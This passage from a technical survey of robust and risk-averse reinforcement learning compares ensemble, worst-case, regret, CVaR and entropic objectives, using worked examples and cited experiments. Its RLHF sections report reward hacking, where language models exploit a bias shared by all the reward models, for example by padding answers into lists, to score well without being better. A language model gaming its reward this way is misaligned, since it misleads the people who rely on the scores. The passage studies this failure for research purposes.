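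The variance penalty can be more pessimistic than the minimum. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three rules are related to the entropic risk measure. The mean is its limit with no caution, the minimum is its limit with unlimited caution, and the variance penalty is an approximation that is exact only if the uncertainty is Gaussian. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 10 and the other two score it 0. The mean is 8 and the variance is 16, so subtracting the whole variance gives −8, which is below the minimum of 0. The entropic measure with the same degree of caution gives 0.8. Training with the penalty would therefore favour an answer that all ten models score 0, even though eight models score the first answer much higher and the other two score both answers the same.

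Coste and colleagues still found clear benefits from the cautious rules. They first had a language model generate up to 12,500 answers and kept the one with the highest combined score. All three rules improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30%, or about 75% when a quarter of the training comparisons were mislabelled. With the mislabelled comparisons, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not.

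When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. A small penalty of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and quality fell significantly. Being cautious about the reward therefore allowed them to restrict changes to the model less.

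Results on real human preferences were less favourable to the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also used ensembles of five and found the minimum inferior overall, though the differences between the rules were small and the mean was usually at or near the top. The diversity of the reward models mattered more. When the largest reward models were used to choose among generated summaries, a single model's choices beat the original language model's output 85.3% of the time. An ensemble that shared its initial training (pretraining) won 87.3% of the time, and one whose members were pretrained separately won 90%.

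### Lost performance or better protection?

The strongest recent evidence of over-caution comes from Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and recorded each method's largest improvement in gold reward over the original model. PPO and GRPO are standard training algorithms that don't account for errors in the reward model.

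| Objective | Highest gold reward |
|---|---|
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |
| Mean of an ensemble | 0.94 |
| Mean minus a disagreement penalty | 1.00 |
| Single reward model, PPO | 1.20 |
| Single reward model, GRPO | 1.27 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |

The worst-case objective did much worse than ignoring the uncertainty. It lets an adversary change the scores of a single reward model within a fixed budget, rather than taking the minimum over an ensemble. Suppose the model's scores for three answers are 10, 5 and 0, and the budget is 12. The adversary does the most damage by taking all 12 points off the answer that the policy gives most often. The policy's best defence is to give the first two answers equally often, for an average score of 7.5 before the adversary's changes, even though the first answer scores twice as high as the second.

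Regret is the gap between a policy's return and the best possible return under the same altered scores. Minimising the worst-case regret in this example means giving the first answer 71% of the time and the second 29%, for an average of 8.5. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, this objective never gives a lower true reward than the worst-case objective. Reward hacking typically breaks that condition, because it involves answers that the reward model ranks too highly. The advantage also depended on the algorithm's details: a simpler version of the regret objective reached 1.17, less than PPO.

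The table is also somewhat unfair to cautious methods because it compares each training run at its best point. A developer without the gold reward model wouldn't know when to stop training, and the main benefit of caution may be that quality falls less after that point. Coste and colleagues compared final scores, which include any such decline. This could explain part of the disagreement between the two papers, although they also used different models, data and forms of caution.

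*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found less reward hacking and better answers on three preference datasets. But *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that caution can backfire when training has two stages. Keeping a model close to its original behaviour while it learned from stored data made reward hacking worse when it later trained on its own new answers.

CVaR objectives for language models usually address the risk of rare bad answers rather than uncertainty about the reward. In *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) train on the worst fraction of a model's answers, so that many harmless answers can't make up for a few toxic ones. They report that GPT-2 and GPT-J did better with this method than with ordinary training, on all prompts and not only on toxic ones.

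In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no single level α suits every use, because too much caution can make answers less helpful or less varied. They train one model whose α the user can change without retraining, and report that it performs about as well as separate models trained for each level.

Both methods apply CVaR to the variation between answers and treat the reward model as correct. They therefore give little protection against reward hacking. An answer that the reward model overrates gets a high score, so it is unlikely to be among the lowest-scoring answers that CVaR averages.

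### When all the reward models share an error

Even the minimum over an ensemble fails if every reward model has the same error. Suppose the true quality of a plain answer is 5 and that of a padded list is 3, but all five reward models add 4 points for lists. They score the plain answer 5 and the list 7. Because the five scores for each answer are identical, the mean, the minimum and the mean minus the variance are all higher for the list. The true reward function isn't in the uncertainty set, so the robust guarantee doesn't apply.

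Eisenstein and colleagues observed this in practice. About 8% of the answers in their dialogue data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, about 50% of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passages copied from the original text. All the reward models gave higher scores to these features, so combining them gave no protection. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) confirms that a larger ensemble doesn't solve the problem, because as reward models with a shared bias are added, the policy converges to the one that is best for their biased average.

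Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can help. If J reward models have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their mean is

σ² · [ 1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J ]

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 60% of a single model's, and adding more models can't reduce it below 50%. Searching through more answers makes the remaining error more harmful, because the search is more likely to find an answer that the models overrate.

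Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If the true quality of the list in the example were 7 and the reward models were right, they would produce the same scores. Finding the error requires an outside measure of quality. A single noisy measure isn't enough, because its errors look like errors shared by all the reward models. They therefore recommend two measures that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate AI judge, because the errors of such measures are less likely to coincide.

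## Which objectives give protection at a smaller cost in average performance?

No objective protects against an error that every candidate model shares. Even when one candidate is close to the truth, a worst-case planner can lose a lot of average return because it gives all the weight to a single model, however improbable. Researchers have tried to reduce this loss in four ways: giving the average some weight, limiting how often the adversary can act, judging a policy by how far it falls short of an alternative, and replacing CVaR's sharp cut-off with a smoother penalty for bad outcomes.

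### Giving the average some weight

The first section introduced the weight λ that Lobo and colleagues use to balance average return against CVaR over models. Their full objective, with the model P̃ drawn from the posterior, is

maximise (1 − λ) · E[R(π, P̃)] + λ · CVaR_α[R(π, P̃)]

This objective is equivalent to a worst case in which the adversary must keep each model's probability between 1 − λ and 1 − λ + λ/α times its original value. In the safe-or-risky example with λ = 0.5 and α = 10%, the adversary can raise the bad model's probability from 0.1 to at most 0.55. The risky action then scores 0.45 × 9 + 0.55 × 4 = 6.25, which beats the safe action's 5. A worst-case planner would act as if the bad model were certain and score the risky action at 4.

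Some of the apparent need for caution comes from calculating the average return badly. A planner who picks the policy with the highest estimated return tends to pick one whose estimate is too high (the optimizer's curse). Lobo and colleagues prove that this bias disappears if the planner averages each policy's return over the posterior, assuming the prior is right. Averaging the transition probabilities first and then planning in the averaged model doesn't remove the bias. In a test with 5 states, 3 actions and 100 observations, planning with the observed frequencies produced returns far below the estimates. Averaging the probabilities reduced this gap slightly, and averaging the returns eliminated it.

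Finding the best policy is NP-hard even when λ = 0 and the objective is the plain average over models. Lobo and colleagues give an exact method for small problems, a mixed-integer linear program that in effect solves one MDP for each sampled model. A binary variable for each state and action forces the policy to be the same in all of them. With 51 states, 5 actions and 100 models, the program needs 255 binary variables, plus 25,500 variables for how often each action occurs in each state under each model.

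The program is limited to policies that never randomise, which can lower the score. In the one-pull version of the two-lever problem with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, pulling either lever scores 2.5, while choosing between them by coin toss scores 5. Lobo and colleagues point out that policies that never randomise are still often preferable, since randomising treatments outside a medical trial may be unethical.

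For larger problems, Lobo and colleagues approximate the objective with a robust MDP in which the adversary can change the models' probabilities separately in each state, within the same limits. This makes dynamic programming possible but brings back the problem with rectangular sets. Suppose the umbrella and sun-hat trader considers every chance of rain between 0.2 and 0.8 equally likely. With λ = 0.5 and α = 5%, her stall is worth 1 under the exact objective but 0.715 under the approximation, because the adversary gives more weight to dry models on the first day and wet ones on the second. This part of the error vanishes if the same models are bad in every state. Lobo and colleagues also bound the total error, but the bound is loose. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, no return exceeds 10, yet the bound can allow a loss of 18 when the models differ only moderately in how often a policy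 visits each state.

They tested both methods on a pest-control problem with 51 population sizes and five control actions. They fitted a population model to 300 observed transitions and drew 100 samples from its posterior. With α = 30% and λ = 0.5, they compared the exact policy with the nominal policy and a policy based on credible regions. The nominal policy had the highest average return but a significant chance of losing more than $5,000. The credible-region policy was safer, but it had a lower average return and still had a heavy tail of losses.

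Lobo and colleagues then varied λ to trace the whole trade-off. The older percentile methods have no such weight, so the researchers shrank the uncertainty sets for those methods in proportion to λ. The mixtures still gave better combinations of average return and CVaR, which suggests that making a badly shaped set smaller isn't enough. However, the researchers scored every policy on the same 100 models they had used to compute it. The result therefore shows that the methods optimise the stated objective well, but it gives much less evidence about how the policies would do in a new model.

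A second test, on a simulator of tumour growth, did use separate models. Each month the policy decided whether to give chemotherapy, and the data were 600 observations from 20 simulated courses of treatment. For well-chosen values of λ, the approximate method beat two deep-learning methods on both average return and CVaR at α = 10%. One of those methods averaged over models at each update, and the other used the worst one. Both also represented values and policies differently from the approximate method, so the objective may not explain the whole difference. On the training models, a larger λ raised CVaR and lowered average return, as expected, but this pattern didn't quite hold on the new models.

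### Limiting how often the worst can happen

An ordinary robust planner prepares for the worst probabilities at every step. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) lets the adversary depart from the nominal model at most D times in a run. Setting D to 0 gives the nominal problem, and setting it to the length of the run gives the usual robust one.

The planner adds a counter to the state for the number of deviations d that the adversary has left. The value of a state is then

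v(s, d) = max over a of min { nominal value of a with d left, lowest value of a in the set with d − 1 left }

When d is 0, only the nominal value applies.

Limiting the adversary's deviations can reverse a decision. In the earlier one-step example, action 1 was worth 8.02 in the nominal model and 7.12 in the worst one, so the robust planner preferred action 2, worth 7.40. Suppose the adversary has one deviation left, and each next state is worth 0.5 more once that deviation has been used. If the adversary deviates now, the decision-maker regains 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 later, so action 1 is worth at least 7.57 and is now better than action 2.

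The computing time grows only in proportion to D. Mannor and colleagues also give a formula for choosing D when deviations are independent. If m is the expected number of deviations and L = log(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the number is no more than

m + (L/3) · (1 + √(1 + 18m/L))

If each of 100 steps has a 5% chance of deviation, the expected number of deviations is 5. The formula gives a limit of 11 at 95% confidence, which is slightly more cautious than the exact limit of 9. A standard robust planner would prepare for deviations at all 100 steps.

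The method assumes that the decision-maker finds out about each deviation after it happens. Mannor and colleagues give the examples of a storm on a helicopter's route and a market crash, both of which are easy to notice. They also allow for events that are only very unlikely under the nominal model, and the planner can then add one or two to D to cover false alarms. If the decision-maker can't observe deviations and the adversary must fix them in advance, the problem is NP-hard in general, but it remains tractable when only the rewards are uncertain.

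A limit D on the number of deviations suits occasional shocks much better than a persistent error in the estimates. If the true chance of a loss is 0.15 at every step and the nominal model has 0.1, every step deviates from the model and a small D gives no guarantee. Mannor and colleagues have an extension in which small deviations count only partly toward the limit, but a persistent error still adds up over a long run.

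The experiment simulated a shop that served 10 customers a day on average for 100 days. On some days a rush of 20 customers arrived at once. It used three probabilities of a rush, with 100,000 runs for each. When D was close to the expected number of rushes, the shop did about as well as one that knew the true probability of a rush. Planning for no rushes or for one every day did worse.

These results favour the method somewhat, because the rushes were independent shocks, as the method assumes. A planner who knows the expected number of rushes could instead include them in the nominal model. The limit on deviations is more useful when the planner has only a rough upper bound on how often shocks occur.

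Mannor, Mebel and Xu's *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (2016) generalises the idea. A set is k-rectangular if the possibilities for the states still to come always form one of at most k sets, whatever has happened so far. An s-rectangular set has k = 1 because earlier choices never restrict later ones, and a set that allows at most D deviations has k = D + 1. The planner tracks which of the k sets applies, which multiplies the number of states by at most k.

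The method requires the decision-maker to learn the actual transition probabilities after each step, but in most problems one sees only the next state. Grand-Clément regards this as an important limitation. He adds that some natural sets need a very large k, and that it isn't clear how to extend the method to runs without a fixed end.

Another way of linking states is a factor model, in which a few unknown distributions determine all the transition probabilities. He also shows that if rewards don't depend on the next state, the worst case over the resulting uncertainty set is the same as over the smallest rectangular set that contains it, so the policy is just as cautious. If rewards do depend on the next state, linking the states can make the policy less cautious, but even evaluating one policy is NP-hard in general.

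### Measuring the shortfall instead of the return

Wang and colleagues' regret objective for language models has a counterpart for uncertain transitions. In model P, the regret of a policy π is

regret(π, P) = max over π′ of R(π′, P) − R(π, P)

A minimax-regret planner minimizes the largest regret over the candidate models. In the safe-or-risky example, the best possible return is 9 in the good model and 5 in the bad one.

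| Action | Regret in the good model | Regret in the bad model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Risky | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The planner therefore takes the risky action, which also has the higher average return (8.5 against 5). Taking it 80% of the time slightly reduces the worst-case regret, to 0.8 in both models. Minimizing worst-case regret does not require probabilities for the models.

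In exchange, the guaranteed return falls from 5 to 4. That matters to someone who must pay a debt of 5, but regret does not measure the guaranteed return. If every action returned 1,000 less in the bad model, all the regrets would stay the same.

Regret also depends on which alternatives exist. Suppose a third action returns 0 in the good model and 9 in the bad one. Its largest regret is 9, the worst of the three, but it raises the best possible return in the bad model to 9. The risky action's largest regret is now 5, while the safe action's is still 4. A planner who can't randomise would therefore switch from the risky action to the safe one, even though they wouldn't choose the third action.

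In a sequential problem, the planner must find the best return in each candidate model and a single policy that comes close to all of them. Rigter approximates this objective in his thesis. He also uses options, short courses of action treated as a single choice, to capture some of the links between uncertainties in different states. Longer options capture more of these links but take more computation. In the thesis, he corrects a claim in an earlier version of the work that the method was exact under certain assumptions.

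A planner often has a more natural comparison than the best possible policy, namely the one already in use. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016), maximise the guaranteed improvement over such a baseline π_B:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of [ R(π, P) − R(π_B, P) ]

The baseline scores 0, so the best policy scores at least 0. If the uncertainty set contains the true model, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline.

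The usual way to get this guarantee is to accept a new policy only if its worst return is higher than the baseline's best return. This compares the two policies in different models. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which the new policy gains 1 in a well-understood state, and then both policies pass through the same uncertain state, worth 10 or −10 depending on the model. The new policy's worst return is −9 and the baseline's best is 10, so the test rejects the new policy, although it's better by exactly 1 in every model. The test would also reject a policy identical to the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's return from the new policy's return within each model removes the uncertainty they share.

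This objective favours the status quo. The rectangular set for the trader's stall allows any value from 0.4 to 1.6. If her baseline is to keep the stall, she turns down a rent of 0.6 because the stall might be worth more, but if her baseline is to rent it out for 0.6, she doesn't take it back because it might be worth less. The objective protects her against doing worse than her current policy, which is of little use if that policy is bad.

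The problem is NP-hard even with an sa-rectangular set, and the best policy may have to randomise. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which choosing by coin toss guarantees an improvement of 0.5 and no deterministic policy guarantees any. But if the planner knows the transition probabilities of the baseline's actions exactly, the baseline's return is a constant and the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP. Their practical algorithm assumes this by setting the error to zero for the baseline's actions and keeping it for all the others, so the planner departs from the baseline only where the data support it.

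Part of the justification for the assumption is that the baseline often produced the data, so its actions are the best understood. When that isn't so, the safety guarantee no longer strictly holds.

The first experiment modelled customers using a website, with results averaged over 40 datasets. With few observations, the nominal policy could be much worse than the baseline. The usual robust method, which solves a robust MDP and then applies the strict test, was safe but improved on the baseline much less than the new algorithm did. A random policy had collected the data, so the usual justification for the new algorithm's main assumption didn't apply, but the algorithm still worked well.

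The second experiment involved buying and selling electricity with a battery. The battery's physics was known, and only price movements were uncertain. The new algorithm did best in most cases, while a robust MDP without a baseline did about as well as ignoring the uncertainty. The comparison averaged only five runs, so it's weaker evidence than the first experiment.

### A smoother aversion to risk

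The entropic risk measure, which appeared earlier in a version for losses, deals with chance rather than model uncertainty. For a return X and a degree of caution β above 0, it is

−(1/β) · log E(e^(−βX))

The entropic risk measure takes every outcome into account but gives exponentially more weight to bad ones. With the two models pooled, the risky action scores 7.7 at β = 0.1 and, as in the first section, 3.7 at β = 0.5. The safe action, worth 5, becomes the better choice once β exceeds about 0.35.

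Dynamic programming works because the exponential of a sum is a product. Rewards already received multiply the score of every remaining option by the same factor, so they don't change which option is best. In the two-step example, an agent with a given β makes the same choice between the sure 4 and the gamble whether the first reward was 0 or 10. Under static CVaR, the agent had to track the target to make that choice.

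The main practical difficulty is that few people know what β they want. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to choose by finding the best policies for all values of β. There are only finitely many, because a small change in β usually leaves the best policy the same. The paper's algorithm, DOLFIN, starts at β = 0 and uses the gap between the best and second-best actions to calculate how far β can move before the policy could change. It moves β that far and repeats, taking small steps near each policy change. In the paper's tests, DOLFIN needed up to 15 times fewer evaluations than trying values on a fine grid.

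The planner then scores each policy on the list by the criterion people care about, such as CVaR or the chance of falling below a threshold. Scoring the policies directly avoids the extra pessimism of an older approach, which optimises a substitute for CVaR called entropic value at risk. This substitute is never higher than CVaR and can be far below it. For the pooled risky action at α = 20%, entropic value at risk is 0.5, while CVaR is 2.5.

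Marthe and colleagues tested the method on a ten-step inventory problem, where the list contained 20 policies. The table shows each method's CVaR and its chance of earning at most a quarter of the best average return.

| Method | CVaR at 5% | CVaR at 10% | Chance of a very low return, per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy on the entropic list | 32.54 | 35.56 | 12.6 |
| Entropic substitute for the criterion | 32.28 | 35.46 | 23.3 |
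| Risk-neutral policy | 31.45 | 34.68 | 111 |
| Criterion applied at every step | 30.00 | 33.80 | 1,540 |

In the last row, nested CVaR was clearly over-cautious. Its policy had a lower static CVaR than the risk-neutral policy, so it gave less protection against bad runs. It also gave up average return, which the risk-neutral policy maximizes by definition.

The entropic list improved CVaR by only about 3% over the risk-neutral policy, but it greatly reduced the chance of a very low return. The main results don't include the average return of the cautious policies, so we can't tell from them how much average return was lost for this protection. The entropic policies also don't depend on the rewards received so far, and a policy that keeps track of them can cut the chance of a very low return to 0.6 per million. However, the list takes much less computation than such a policy when rewards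 can take many values.

Discounting complicates the method. Multiplying a reward by γ also reduces its risk, so the planner has to multiply β by γ at each step. With γ = 0.9, the degree of caution, β, falls to about a tenth of its starting value after 22 steps. Because β changes, the best action in a state depends on the time step.

The alternative is to apply the measure at every step with the same β. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that there is then always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and doesn't randomise. As is usual with nested measures, the drawback is that a policy's score no longer depends only on the distribution of the total return.

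Recent theoretical work studies how much data this recursive version needs. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a simulator that can produce samples for any state and action. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) assumes only a fixed dataset collected by some other policy, which is closer to the situation in a hospital or a shop.

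### Choosing α or the size of the set

The same α can reduce average performance slightly in one problem and substantially in another. In the experiments that broke CVaR ties by average cost, tightening α from 20% to 2% hardly changed the average cost of stock control but added about half an hour to the average journey across Los Angeles. A planner can therefore infer little from a conventional level such as 5% about how much average return they will give up.

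It's better to draw a trade-off curve like Xu and Mannor's, by computing policies for several settings and plotting each policy's average return against its protection. The setting might be α, the weight λ, the number of deviations D or the radius of an uncertainty set. Once the planner has discarded the dominated policies, the slope of the curve shows how much average return is lost for a little more protection, and the decision-maker can stop where that loss becomes too large. DOLFIN's list makes the curve easy to plot, because a single calculation provides all the policies.

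The planner should measure both average performance and protection on models that were not used to compute the policies. In the tumour experiment, the trade-off was orderly on the training models but became blurred on new ones. Some of that blurring may have been noise, because the CVaR at α = 10% depended on at most ten new models. Measuring protection takes many models. With 1,000, the worst 5% would contain 50.

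Picking the best of several settings brings back the optimizer's curse. If ten settings are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be about 1.5 too high on average. A planner who needs a reliable estimate of the chosen policy's performance has to test the policy again on another set of models.

As in the tests of the VaR update, new models drawn from the same posterior can't show that the posterior's assumptions are wrong. In the pest-control problem, Lobo and colleagues fitted an exponential growth model to data from a simulator with logistic growth, where population growth slows as the population gets larger. More samples from the fitted model would have had the same error. Running each policy in the simulator would have shown whether its caution protected against that error.
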